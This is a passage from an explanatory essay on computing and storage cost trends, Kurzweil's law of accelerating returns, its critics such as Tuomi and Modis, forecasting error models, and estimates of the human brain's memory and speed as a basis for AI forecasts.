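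Kurzweil is right that irregular doublings don't disprove a long exponential trend. A nearly 19,000-fold rise in transistor count over 29 years supports him better than it supports Tuomi's claim that Moore's law "never was valid". But three of Tuomi's points still hold after Kurzweil's reply. First, the 18-month figure had no basis in Moore's work or in the price data available when it became popular. Second, computing power has no definition independent of the task, and computer makers tuned their software to score well on the standard tests. Third, Tuomi argued that the industry's progress reflected unusual economic conditions that were ending, so the old rates would become a worse guide to the future. Processors did run into trouble within a few years, though the first cause was physical, not economic.

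### Why processors stopped getting faster

For three decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. The power a transistor uses when it switches is proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its former size and lower the voltage in proportion. Capacitance also drops to 0.7, and the transistor can switch 1/0.7 times as often. Its power is then 0.7 × 0.49 / 0.7 = 0.49 of what it was. Its area is 0.49 of what it was too, so a square millimetre of chip gives off the same heat as before while holding twice as many transistors, each 40% faster.

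This pattern, known as Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor that works at a lower voltage must also turn on at a lower voltage, which makes it leak more current when it is off. The leakage grows roughly tenfold for every tenth of a volt that the turn-on voltage drops. If the voltage stays the same in the example above, each transistor uses as much power as before in half the area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation.

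Manufacturers responded by holding clock speeds down. In Nordhaus's data, the median clock speed rose by 32% a year between the 1990s and 2000–2006, to 1.8 gigahertz. The fastest desktop processors run at about 6 gigahertz, whereas the median would have reached about 1,000 gigahertz by 2026 if it had kept rising at that pace.

Transistors kept shrinking, so manufacturers used the extra ones to put several processors, or cores, on a chip. More cores help only when a program can divide its work. If a fraction p of the work can be divided among n cores, the program runs faster by a factor of

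1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 90% of a program's work can be divided among cores, 16 cores make it run 6.4 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it run more than 10 times as fast. In 1999, Gray expected chips of this kind and complained that computer scientists had yet to make parallel programming easy. Because the gain from extra cores depends on how much of the work can be divided, the trend in price-performance has depended even more on the task since the mid-2000s. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which is easy to divide among cores. Graphics chips, which have thousands of simple cores, suit this work far better than ordinary processors do.

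The next dispute was over whether transistors were still getting cheaper. Shrinking transistors makes each one cheaper only if the number on a wafer grows faster than the cost of processing the wafer. If the number doubles and the wafer costs 50% more, each transistor becomes 25% cheaper. After the 28-nanometre generation, which entered production in about 2011, manufacturers had to print the finest patterns in several passes, and this raised the cost of each wafer. Handel Jones of the consultancy International Business Strategies argued that the cost per transistor would stop falling at that point. Intel replied with charts in which its own cost per transistor continued to fall at 14 and 10 nanometres.

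Both could be right, because Jones was estimating costs for companies that buy chips from contract manufacturers, while Intel was describing its own factories. Both also had commercial interests. In 2023 Milind Shah of Google, a large buyer, presented figures in which the cost per transistor had stayed roughly flat since the 28-nanometre generation. That favours Jones, although a buyer's cost includes the manufacturer's margin.

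Supercomputer performance began growing more slowly at about the same time. The Top500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers. The fastest machine in June 2003, Japan's Earth Simulator, performed 36 trillion operations per second. China's Tianhe-2 reached 34 quadrillion in June 2013, over 900 times as many, but the American machine Frontier reached 1.19 quintillion in June 2023, only 35 times as many as Tianhe-2. The time it took for the top speed to double rose from one year to almost two. The list doesn't measure price-performance, since a government can buy a faster machine by spending more, and many companies don't submit their large AI systems. But it shows that the biggest public buyers of computing were no longer getting faster machines at the old rate.

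### AI chips

The most widely used estimates for later chips come from the research group Epoch AI. *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, examined 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 and found that operations per second per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* (2023), by Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos, put the doubling time at 2.1 years for chips used in machine learning. Both estimates compare chips using the same number format.

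In late 2024 Epoch estimated the improvement at about 30% a year. If that means 30% more computing per dollar, the doubling time is 2.6 years. If it means that the same computing costs 30% less, the doubling time is 1.9 years. Tuomi confused these two measures. Either rate is much slower than the yearly doubling of the 1990s. The estimate also predates the memory shortage of 2025–2026, which raised the cost of an important part of every AI chip.

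Advertised figures show much faster progress because AI chips have switched to less precise numbers. A 32-bit number carries about seven significant digits, while a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Circuits for short numbers are smaller, so more of them fit on a chip, and the numbers take less time to move. Neural networks tolerate the loss of precision well, but weather models and engineering simulations often can't.

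Nvidia's specifications can be used to roughly separate the two effects. Its 2017 V100 chip could perform 125 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The B200, announced in 2024, performs about 9,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers, 72 times as many. On 16-bit numbers it performs about 2,250 trillion, 18 times as many as the V100. The remaining factor of four comes from using shorter numbers.

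Even the factor of 18 overstates the gain for a buyer, because the B200 joins two large pieces of silicon and costs more. If a V100 cost $10,000 and a B200 costs $35,000, 16-bit price-performance rose about fivefold in seven years, or doubled every three years. With the advertised figures, it doubled every 1.6 years. A company that can run its models on 4-bit numbers benefits from the faster rate, but that rate can't continue for long because there are few bits left to remove.

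Many AI developers rent their chips, and rental prices follow a different trend. Nordhaus's method shows why. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and loses 25% of its value each year, and interest is 10%. Owning it then costs $10,500 a year. If customers use it around the clock, the owner has to charge $1.20 an hour, plus electricity and other running costs. If they use it for only 2,000 hours a year, the owner has to charge $5.25 an hour, plus the same kinds of running costs. Owners can also charge more when chips are scarce. In June 2025 Amazon cut its prices for machines with Nvidia's H100 chip by up to 44%, although the chip had been on the market since 2022. As with memory, a few years of rental prices reflect supply and demand more than technology.

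### The storage and computing curves side by side

The rates of improvement for disks and computers rose and fell together for half a century. The early storage figures below are for areal density, because consistent early prices are scarce.

| Period | Computing: years to double price-performance | Storage: years to double density or halve price |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s and 1960s | 1.6–1.8 (Nordhaus) | 1.7, disk density (Computer History Museum) |
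| 1970s and 1980s | 2.2–2.4 (Nordhaus) | 3.1, disk density (Computer History Museum) |
| 1990s and early 2000s | 0.9–1.1 (Nordhaus) | 1.0–1.5, disk density (Grochowski and Halem) |
| Since about 2010 | 2–3, AI chips (Epoch AI) | 4.4–5.0, disk price (Backblaze; Lauhoff and Shahidi) |

Kurzweil's law doesn't explain why both technologies slowed down in the 1970s and sped up again around 1990, even though the shared pattern seems at first to give him the evidence he wanted that chips weren't a special case. Demand for personal computers does explain the timing. Tuomi notes that desktop computers' clock speeds took off in about 1994 and suggests that more demanding operating systems and consumers' interest in multimedia were responsible. Those uses also required larger disks.

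The slowdowns came within about ten years of one another. Clock speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s, disk and DRAM prices began to fall more slowly in about 2010, and the cost of a transistor may have stopped falling soon after. Disks were limited by heat that flips magnetic grains, and chips by current that leaks through transistors. In both cases, no successor technology arrived in time to keep up the old pace. Kurzweil's paradigms have replaced one another often enough to make a timely successor a reasonable hope, but not often enough to show that one will always arrive.

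Since then the curves have diverged. AI chips still double their price-performance every two or three years, while disks take four or five. Kurzweil could fairly count the graphics chip as a new paradigm, since it replaced the ordinary processor for neural networks. But it did much less for programs that can't split their work into parallel parts, and it didn't cut the cost of storing or moving data by as much. Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos found that the memory capacity and bandwidth of AI chips doubled only about every four years. The fastest progress since 2010 has been in one kind of calculation, which customers would pay a great deal for and which happened to suit the hardware that engineers could still improve.

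## Does an exponential trend amount to acceleration, and how well does it forecast?

An exponential trend grows by larger amounts over time, but its doubling time stays constant. If a dollar buys twice as much storage every two years, each doubling adds more gigabytes per dollar than the last. Over the same years, the price of a gigabyte might fall from $8 to $4 to $2, with a smaller saving each time. The trend therefore seems to accelerate on a chart of gigabytes per dollar and to slow down on a chart of dollars per gigabyte, though the doubling time is the same on both. Kurzweil's law requires a doubling time that keeps getting shorter.

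### Four curves that start alike

The table gives one example each of four kinds of growth. All four start at 1 in year 0 and grow by about 10% a year at first.

| Curve | Value y after t years | Growth rate | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | e^(0.1t) | 0.1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 | 55 | 148 |
| Superexponential (double exponential) | exp[5(e^(0.02t) − 1)] | 0.1 × e^(0.02t) | 3.0 | 12 | 61 | 458 | 5,385 |
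| Logistic (S-shaped) | 100 / (1 + 99e^(−0.1t)) | 0.1 × (1 − y/100) | 2.7 | 6.9 | 17 | 36 | 60 |
| Hyperbolic | (1 − 0.02t)^(−5) | 0.1 × y^0.2 | 3.1 | 13 | 98 | 3,125 | infinite |

After ten years the four values are within 15% of one another, so nobody could tell from ten years of ordinary price data which curve the prices were following. After forty years the highest value is almost ninety times the lowest.

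A logistic curve looks exponential at first because its ceiling barely slows growth while the curve is far below it. At 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate is 99% of what it would be with no ceiling. When the curve reaches a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential that matches its early part is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p). The gap is 1% when the curve is at 1% of its ceiling, 11% at 10% and 100% at 50%.

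The hyperbolic curve is also superexponential, but it reaches infinity at a finite date. In the example, the first doubling takes 6.5 years, the second 5.6 and the third 4.9. Each takes 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into fifty years. Open Philanthropy recounts that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues drew attention to this property in 1960 with a curve for world population. Their paper's title gave the date of infinite population as Friday, 13 November 2026, but population growth has slowed since the late 1960s.

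A plain exponential contains no such date. The one in the table doubles every 6.9 years from any starting point, and every stretch of it has the same shape once the vertical scale is adjusted. Redrawing the chart with a taller or shorter axis moves the "knee" where the curve seems to turn upward. Kurzweil accepts that growth stays finite. He claims in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that smooth growth at some point becomes large enough to transform the world.

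Forecasting AGI from a cost trend requires a separate estimate of how much computing AGI needs. Kurzweil gets his dates by comparing computing power with the human brain. He estimates that simulating what each brain region does would take 10^16 calculations per second, and that simulating every neuron in detail would take 10^19. The higher figure is about ten doublings above the lower one, so it delays the date by about ten years if computing per dollar doubles every year, or twenty-five years if it doubles every two and a half years.

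### Kurzweil's model of double exponential growth

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, contains Kurzweil's mathematical argument for a shrinking doubling time. V is the computing speed that a dollar buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. The model first assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge, and that faster computers produce new knowledge proportionally faster:

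V = c1 × W

dW/dt = c2 × V

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c1c2W. Knowledge and speed then both grow exponentially, at the constant rate c1c2. In this model, using better computers to help design better computers produces only steady exponential growth, not acceleration.

Kurzweil then adds the resources that people spend on computing, N, and assumes that they grow exponentially too:

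N = c3 × e^(c4t)

dW/dt = c2 × N × V = c1c2c3 × e^(c4t) × W

The growth rate of W is now c1c2c3 × e^(c4t), which rises by the same percentage each year as spending does. The solution is

W = W0 × exp[(c1c2c3/c4) × (e^(c4t) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, like the one in the table. Kurzweil's 2001 essay has an earlier version of the algebra, which ends with a constant raised to the power t². That is superexponential, but its growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage, so it isn't a double exponential.

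All the acceleration comes from the assumption that N, spending on computing, keeps growing. If spending levels off, the model reduces to an ordinary exponential. Spending can't outgrow the economy forever. If it starts at 2% of the economy and grows 15% a year while the economy grows 3%, it would equal the whole economy in about 35 years. Kurzweil also expects technology to speed up economic growth, but that claim needs its own evidence.

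The model also assumes that new knowledge never gets harder to find. If the growth of knowledge is instead proportional to N × W^(1 − β), where β is positive, W eventually grows at the constant rate c4/β. Even a small β therefore eventually turns the double exponential into an ordinary one. For example, if spending grows 10% a year and β is 0.5, knowledge ends up growing 20% a year.

Kurzweil's own data suggest that something of this kind happened. He fits the computing record of the twentieth century with the formula

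calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The growth rate in this formula rises by about 1.2% a year, so the model implies that spending on computing grew at the same rate. Spending actually grew far faster, since the industry hardly existed in 1950 and, according to Kurzweil, spending had reached about a trillion dollars a year by 2005. If spending had grown by only 10% a year, the doubling time in the model would have fallen from about two years in 1950 to about a week in 2000, but the actual doubling time in 2000 was about a year.

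The appendix also considers other feedback rules. If knowledge grows at a rate proportional to W², it follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil rejects this because matter and energy appear to be finite, and because he thinks a double exponential fits the data. He prefers a rule with an extra term, W × ln W, which he justifies by analogy with networks. He argues that each user of a network of n people gains a benefit proportional to log n, so the whole network's value is proportional to n × log n. This rule gives a double exponential even if spending doesn't grow. But nobody has measured W, and whether the model predicts steady growth, acceleration or infinity at a finite date depends on the choice between W, W × ln W and W².

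Kurzweil's fitted formula can be compared with what happened after he published it. It gives a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950, 1.2 years in 2000 and 10.5 months in 2026. Epoch AI's estimates for AI chips are between two and three years. For 2024 the formula gives about 2 × 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000. Nvidia's B200, at the $35,000 assumed earlier, provides about 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second on 4-bit numbers for $1,000, roughly a hundredth as many. Kurzweil's "calculation" isn't exactly a 4-bit operation, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain. The change in doubling time is clearer evidence because it doesn't depend on the unit, and doubling times got longer when the formula predicted they would get shorter.

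### Did information technology speed up before then?

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) provides the best statistical support for Kurzweil. It uses records that Koh and Magee published in 2006, so the data end before the slowdowns in disks and memory. The six series measure storage per unit of volume, bandwidth and calculating speed, each with and without cost taken into account. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. The storage technologies run from punched cards to tape, magnetic disks and optical disks.

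The statistical model is a family of curves that includes the exponential as a special case:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

As λ approaches zero, this becomes an exponential. If λ is positive, growth is slower than exponential, and if it is negative, the curve is a hyperbola that reaches infinity in the year −(α + 1/λ)/β. In all six series the best-fitting λ was negative and the difference from zero was statistically significant, so Nagy and his co-authors rejected a constant doubling time. The estimated dates of infinity were too uncertain to be meaningful. Infinite performance is also physically impossible, so a hyperbolic trend would have to break down first.

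Nagy and colleagues also fitted Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of exponentials joined at a single break. They compared these with the hyperbola using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The joined exponentials scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four. They considered the differences too small to choose between the curves.

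This leaves Kurzweil's law with much less support than the word "superexponential" suggests. A test on the whole period would reject a constant rate just as firmly if progress was slow before the 1940s and then steady at a faster rate. Nordhaus found such a break in computing around the Second World War. One such increase doesn't show whether another will follow. Each series also includes only record performances, which leaves out periods when typical products didn't improve.

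### How well do trends predict?

A trend can be useful for forecasting without being a law of nature. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested several rules on 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy and computer hardware. For each year in the past they fitted every rule to the earlier data only and then compared its forecasts with what happened next. The two most successful rules were a general form of Moore's law and a law that Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936:

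Moore: cost = B × e^(−mt)

Wright: cost = B × x^(−w)

Progress depends on time (t) in Moore's law and on cumulative production (x), the number of units manufacturers have ever made, in Wright's law. Production may matter because manufacturers learn by making things.

Wright's law forecast best, but Moore's law was close behind. The economist Devendra Sahal had already explained that Wright's law turns into Moore's law, with m = w × g, if cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g. For example, if production grows at 40% a year and w is 0.5, costs fall at 20% a year under either law. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, so they could hardly distinguish the two laws from their data. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one law gave a large error, the other usually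 did too, in the same direction.

The two laws give different forecasts when production growth slows. If growth in the example drops from 40% to 10% a year, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall by only 5% a year, while Moore's law still predicts 20%. This matters for disks, which lost part of their market when laptops moved to flash. Anyone who extrapolates a price trend over time also assumes that demand will keep growing as it did before.

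Exponential improvement is common, which weakens the argument from storage to AGI. Many chemicals have become exponentially cheaper, though more slowly than digital storage, although *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a review by MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, quotes a popular book, *The Second Machine Age*, which attributes the slow progress of batteries to their being chemical and not digital. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports average cost declines of about 10% a year for low-density polyethylene, 3% for Japanese beer and 2% for American milk, compared with 44% for hard disks. Storage differs from these products only in how fast its cost falls, so a steady exponential decline is not by itself a sign of an approaching singularity.

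Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's price as a random walk with drift:

ln(price this year) = ln(price last year) + μ + noise

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and the noise has a standard deviation K. In a conventional trend-line model, a price that rises above the line is expected to return to it. In a random walk, the rise is permanent and carries into every later forecast. A forecaster using a trend line would therefore expect the memory price rise of 2026 to disappear, while one using a random walk would expect it to last. Neither is quite right, since high margins will probably fall but may not return to their earlier level. Still, Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

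The model gives a formula for the typical error of a forecast τ years ahead, when the forecaster has estimated the drift from m yearly changes:

typical error in ln(price) = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The first term under the root is the noise that builds up year after year, which even a forecaster who knew the true drift would face. The second term appears because the forecaster has to estimate the drift from past data, and a small error in the yearly rate adds up over time. Over long periods the second term dominates, and the forecast error grows almost in proportion to the number of years.

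For hard disks, Farmer and Lafond had twenty years of data, or 19 yearly changes, and found K to be 0.32. The table uses the formula, with K assumed known, to show the factor by which the actual price would typically be above or below the forecast.

| Years ahead | Typical error with 19 yearly changes | Typical error with 5 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 5 | 2.2 times | 2.8 times |
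| 10 | 3.5 times | 5.8 times |
| 20 | 7.8 times | 25 times |

Real errors are larger than these. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, so the errors cancel less often than independent noise would. When Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on more than 6,000 past forecasts for 53 technologies, it predicted squared errors only about half as large as the actual ones. Adding a correlation between neighbouring years fixed this, and the errors then grew with time much as the theory predicted. Progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted in forecasts more than eleven years ahead, though few of their series were long enough to test this.

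An eightfold error over twenty years may not matter much to someone who expects prices to fall 100,000-fold. If disk prices fall 44% a year, they drop by a factor of eight in three and a half years. Kurzweil makes a similar point when he says that very large errors in his estimate of the brain's capacity move his dates by only a few years. But this depends on prices continuing to fall that fast. At 13% a year, the rate of decline since 2012, the same drop takes fifteen years.

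Technologies that improve faster are also harder to predict. Across the data, each extra ten percentage points of yearly improvement went with about eight more points of noise. Storage and computing, which people extrapolate most often, are therefore among the technologies that a single trend line forecasts least well.

### Two disk forecasts and their outcomes

Disk prices are a hard test of the model's assumption that the drift stays constant. A decline of 44% a year would have cut prices about 1,900-fold between 2012 and 2025, but they fell about sixfold. The forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 300, while the formula gives a typical error of a factor of 4.5 over thirteen years. On a logarithmic scale, that is nearly four times the typical error, which is too large for bad luck to be a good explanation. The rate of decline had changed, as the physics of magnetic grains suggested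 it would.

Experts who knew the physics also extrapolated too far. In *After Hard Drives—What Comes Next?* (2009), Mark Kryder and Chang Soo Kim compared disks with the memory technologies that might replace them by 2020, assuming that disk density would keep growing about 40% a year. A 2.5-inch drive with two platters would then hold about 40 terabytes in 2020 and cost about $40, or $1 per terabyte.

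If the density of the best disks had grown 40% a year from 2008, it would have reached about 21,500 billion bits per square inch by 2020. The best disks of 2025 had reached only 2,130 billion. At that density, the drive that Kryder and Kim described would hold only about 4 terabytes. Their price forecast was further off than their capacity forecast. Backblaze was paying $14 per terabyte in November 2022, even though it buys larger drives, which are usually cheaper per terabyte.

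By the random-walk formula, a forecast eleven years ahead is typically off by a factor of 3.8, and an error of a factor of 14 is about two typical errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution, progress should fall that far short of the forecast about once in forty tries. Kryder and Kim had some justification for their growth rate, since they used it as a yardstick for rival technologies and density had grown 39% a year between 2003 and 2011. But they gave a single figure for 2020, without showing how wide the range of likely outcomes was.

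In 2022, Backblaze made a more modest forecast that it would pay one cent per gigabyte by mid-2025. It was paying 1.4 cents at the time, so the price had to fall by about 12% a year, slower than the 15% of the previous thirteen years. The industry average was 1.6 cents in 2023 and still 1.5 cents in 2025. Backblaze may have paid a little less than the average, but the average fell much more slowly than the forecast required.

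The formula gives an expected error of about 1.7 times after two and a half years, so an error of about 1.5 times doesn't show that the trend of the 2010s has ended. But even for a company whose business depends on buying disks, a thirteen-year record was little help in forecasting the next two or three years.

### Can one S-curve always follow another?

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant, argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that people should expect such disappointments because natural growth follows logistic curves. He starts from the rule that growth is proportional both to what a process has already achieved and to what remains. One of his examples is cumulative oil production in the United States, which closely followed an exponential curve from 1859 to 1951 and then fell below it.

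He then tries to estimate how much growth is left. When a logistic curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% above it, a gap he considers large enough for people to notice. At that point, only about a sevenfold increase remains. He also argues that a process still below about a tenth of its ceiling can't have had a serious effect on society. From these two points and his examples, he concludes that trends which already matter to society have at most a fourteenfold increase left.

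The conclusion doesn't follow, because a curve that hasn't yet bent is below 13% of its ceiling but could be at a tenth of it or a millionth. Only the rule about social effects excludes a millionth, and that rule doesn't hold for computers. They had transformed offices by 1990, and the computing power a dollar buys has since grown many thousandfold. Noise in real data makes the ceiling even harder to find. Disk prices typically differ from their trend by about 30% in a single year, which would hide a 15% gap between the curve and an exponential.

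Several of Modis's own predictions have failed. He expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow less than eightfold after 2012, to at most about 25 billion, but Apple's M3 Max of 2023 has 92 billion. He expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% of the population within about ten years, though he allowed for another wave later. By 2023 about two-thirds of the world's people were online. American oil production passed its 1970 peak in 2018, after hydraulic fracturing let drillers extract oil from rock they had not been able to use.

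Kurzweil has answered this kind of criticism with an argument similar to the oil example. When the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked Kurzweil whether he had picked data points to suit his curves, Kurzweil replied that adding more machines reveals "a cascade of 'S-curves'", with each curve belonging to one paradigm and giving way to the next.

Modis accepts that S-curves follow one another but says the series also forms a larger S-curve. For example, scientists discovered the stable chemical elements in four waves over three centuries, and together the waves formed one logistic curve with an obvious ceiling. In *there will be no singularity extended*, Modis (2011) adds that slow periods separate the waves, and elsewhere he expects these periods to last about as long as the fast ones. Disk density has followed this pattern, growing quickly until 1971, slowly for two decades, then in a burst,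 and slowly again after about 2011.

Kurzweil's reply depends on assumptions about the size and timing of each new paradigm's improvement. A cascade is exponential only if successive improvements are similar in size and arrive at regular intervals. If each paradigm improves performance a thousandfold and a new one takes over every twenty years, growth averages 41% a year. If the next paradigm takes thirty years to arrive, the average drops to 26%. Superexponential growth requires the improvements to get larger or the intervals to get shorter. Kurzweil gives reasons to expect successors, such as the money that flows into research when an old method reaches its limits, but these reasons are little help in predicting the size or date of the next improvement.

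Modis and Kurzweil have also argued over a much longer series, the turning points of cosmic and human history. Modis compiled the list, from the Big Bang to the internet, and Kurzweil used it for a central chart in his book. Modis fitted an exponential to the amount of change at each successive event. Plotted against calendar time, the curve becomes a hyperbola because the gaps between events shrink towards zero. It predicted new milestones in about 2009, 2015 and 2018, and infinite change by about 2023. His logistic curve predicted the next milestone in 2033. Modis reports in a later update, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, that none of the three milestones expected by 2018 appeared.

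This is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone has to decide what counts as a milestone. Another compiler might include the neural network advances of the 2010s. Modis also concedes that people remember recent events better than distant ones, which could create the whole pattern without any acceleration. Kurzweil called it "utterly invalid" to extend his chart of these events into the future, so the failure of the exponential fit doesn't refute his forecasts.

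Refuting the claim about cascades requires first specifying the product, the measure and the longest gap the claim allows. For disk density, the long-run growth rate of 41% a year would be a fair standard. Density fell behind that rate after 2015, and by 2025 it was about a fifteenth of the level the rate implied. If heat-assisted recording brings several years of growth well above 41%, Kurzweil's account of disks will fit the data again. If growth only returns to 41%, the cascade will have resumed, but density will remain below the earlier trend, so long-run progress will have been slower than an unbroken exponential.

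Kurzweil's fitted formula for computing already makes a testable prediction, a doubling time of ten months in 2030. If AI chips still take two years or more to double by then, the formula will have been wrong about the direction of change for most of three decades. A defender could still say that the next paradigm is on its way, and unless the defender sets a deadline, no slow period would be long enough to disprove that claim. Modis can similarly attribute any growth beyond a predicted ceiling to a new S-curve.

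## How much does cheap hardware contribute to AI capability?

Cheaper chips account for roughly a fifth of the recent growth in the computing that developers use to train the largest AI models. Higher spending accounts for most of the rest. Cheaper disks now contribute almost nothing, although nobody could have afforded to store the training data at 1950s disk prices. Better algorithms have contributed about three times as much as cheaper chips.

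Researchers could make estimates like these only once large models existed. Before that, people usually turned hardware forecasts into AI forecasts by comparing computers with the human brain.

### Matching human memory

Estimates of human memory differ by eleven powers of ten because they measure different things. *How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986) estimated how much people can show that they remember. According to *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988), Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then answered questions minutes or days later. He compared their scores with those of people who had never seen the material and found that they had retained about two bits per second of study, whatever the material. Over seventy years of sixteen-hour days, that would be 3 × 10^9 bits before any forgetting. Landauer's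 own estimates were around 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes.

Other estimates are based on counting the brain's parts. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) assumes that each synapse stores one byte, which gives a total of 100 terabytes.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, measured the capacity of a synapse more directly. Using electron-microscope images of rat brains, they found 17 pairs of synapses that joined the same nerve fibre to the same branch of a receiving cell. Both synapses in a pair had carried the same signals, so any difference in size showed how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength. The sizes within a pair typically varied by 8.3%, while the largest synapses in the sample were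 60 times the size of the smallest. The number of sizes that an observer could tell apart, being right 69% of the time, is therefore

ln(60) / ln(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26

Storing one of 26 values takes 4.7 bits. Bartol and his co-authors gave no total for the brain, but 100 trillion synapses at 4.7 bits each would hold about 59 terabytes.

For his first estimate, Kurzweil assumes that an expert knows about 100,000 "chunks" of a subject, that these are 1% of everything the expert knows, and that each chunk takes a million bits. For his second, he allows 10,000 bits for every connection in the brain. The highest estimate, by the mathematician John von Neumann, counts every nerve impulse in a lifetime. The table shows the cost of storing each amount at $14 per terabyte, the price Backblaze was paying for disks in 2022.

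| What the estimate counts | Bits | Cost on disk |
|---|---|---|
| What people retain in memory tests (Landauer) | 10^9 | less than a cent |
| Chunks of knowledge (Kurzweil) | 10^13 | $18 |
| Synapses at 4.7 bits each | 5 × 10^14 | $820 |
| Synapses at one byte each (Moravec) | 8 × 10^14 | $1,400 |
| Connections at 10,000 bits each (Kurzweil) | 10^18 | $1.75 million |
| All nerve impulses in a lifetime (von Neumann) | 10^20 | $175 million |

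The synapse counts are upper limits. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* distinguishes the number of states a synapse can take from how much information a network of synapses can store and reliably retrieve. Landauer speculated that people retrieve facts so flexibly because the brain has far more capacity than it needs to store them.

By his estimate, 34 of IBM's first disk drives could have held everything an adult remembers, for about $1.2 million in 1957. Even the storage implied by synapse counts now costs less than a laptop. If storage had been the obstacle to AGI, most of these estimates imply that the obstacle would have disappeared long ago.

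### Matching the brain's speed

Estimates of the brain's computing speed also vary widely. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that in the 1970s he compared switching in the brain and in computer circuits and estimated that the brain performs about 10^12 operations per second. AI researchers' computers then ran at 10^6, so people thought the estimate was horribly pessimistic.

His 1998 estimate is a hundred times higher and starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

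1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which brings the total to 10^14. Moravec checked this against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its specialized chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at a thirtieth of that speed, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had independently measured how much of his brainpower Kasparov could apply.

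Kurzweil estimated the whole brain's computing power by scaling up from other parts of it. Software that locates sounds as well as people do needs about 10^11 calculations per second, and he assigns that task to a thousandth of the brain's nerve cells, which gives 10^14 for the whole brain. Scaling up from a simulation of part of the cerebellum gave 10^15. He rounded these estimates up to 10^16, the figure he based his dates on, and used 10^19 as an upper bound.

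The estimates of 10^12 and 10^19 are about 23 doublings apart. If price-performance doubles every two years, the higher estimate puts the date about 46 years later.

Moravec predicted that a $1,000 computer would reach his figure of 10^14 in the 2020s, and he was about right. At the price assumed earlier for Nvidia's B200 chip, $1,000 bought 6 × 10^13 operations per second on 16-bit numbers in 2024, and about four times as many on 4-bit numbers. Both figures were far short of the 10^16 that Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, expected $1,000 to buy by about 2023. Supercomputers had passed 10^16 in 2011, about when he expected, but that speed did not make any of them intelligent.

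Neither Kurzweil nor Moravec expected hardware alone to be enough. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec predicted that robots would begin to rival human intelligence in 2050, although their computers would run at the same 10^14 instructions per second. Kurzweil allowed about a decade after the hardware for the software to catch up.

Kurzweil also bases his date for the singularity on a hardware comparison. In the reconstruction given in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he argues that by the mid-2040s the computers produced each year will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains today. AI Impacts asks why the transformation should come only at a factor of a billion, when by his own figures new computers would match all human brains in the early 2030s. It also points out that he never compares the speed of progress in software with that in hardware.

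Moravec wrongly reasoned that AI research would wait for cheap computers because nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when "inexpensive original-model humans" were available. But he noted in the same article that developers could train a program once on a large computer and then copy it to any number of small ones. Copying makes it worthwhile to spend far more than $20 million on training.

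In a 1998 exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the largest one available to any researcher. He suggested that if computing power was what mattered, the field should give supercomputers to a few people and fire everyone else. AI companies later partly did this by concentrating their computing on a few very large training runs, but they also hired more researchers.

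### Biological anchors

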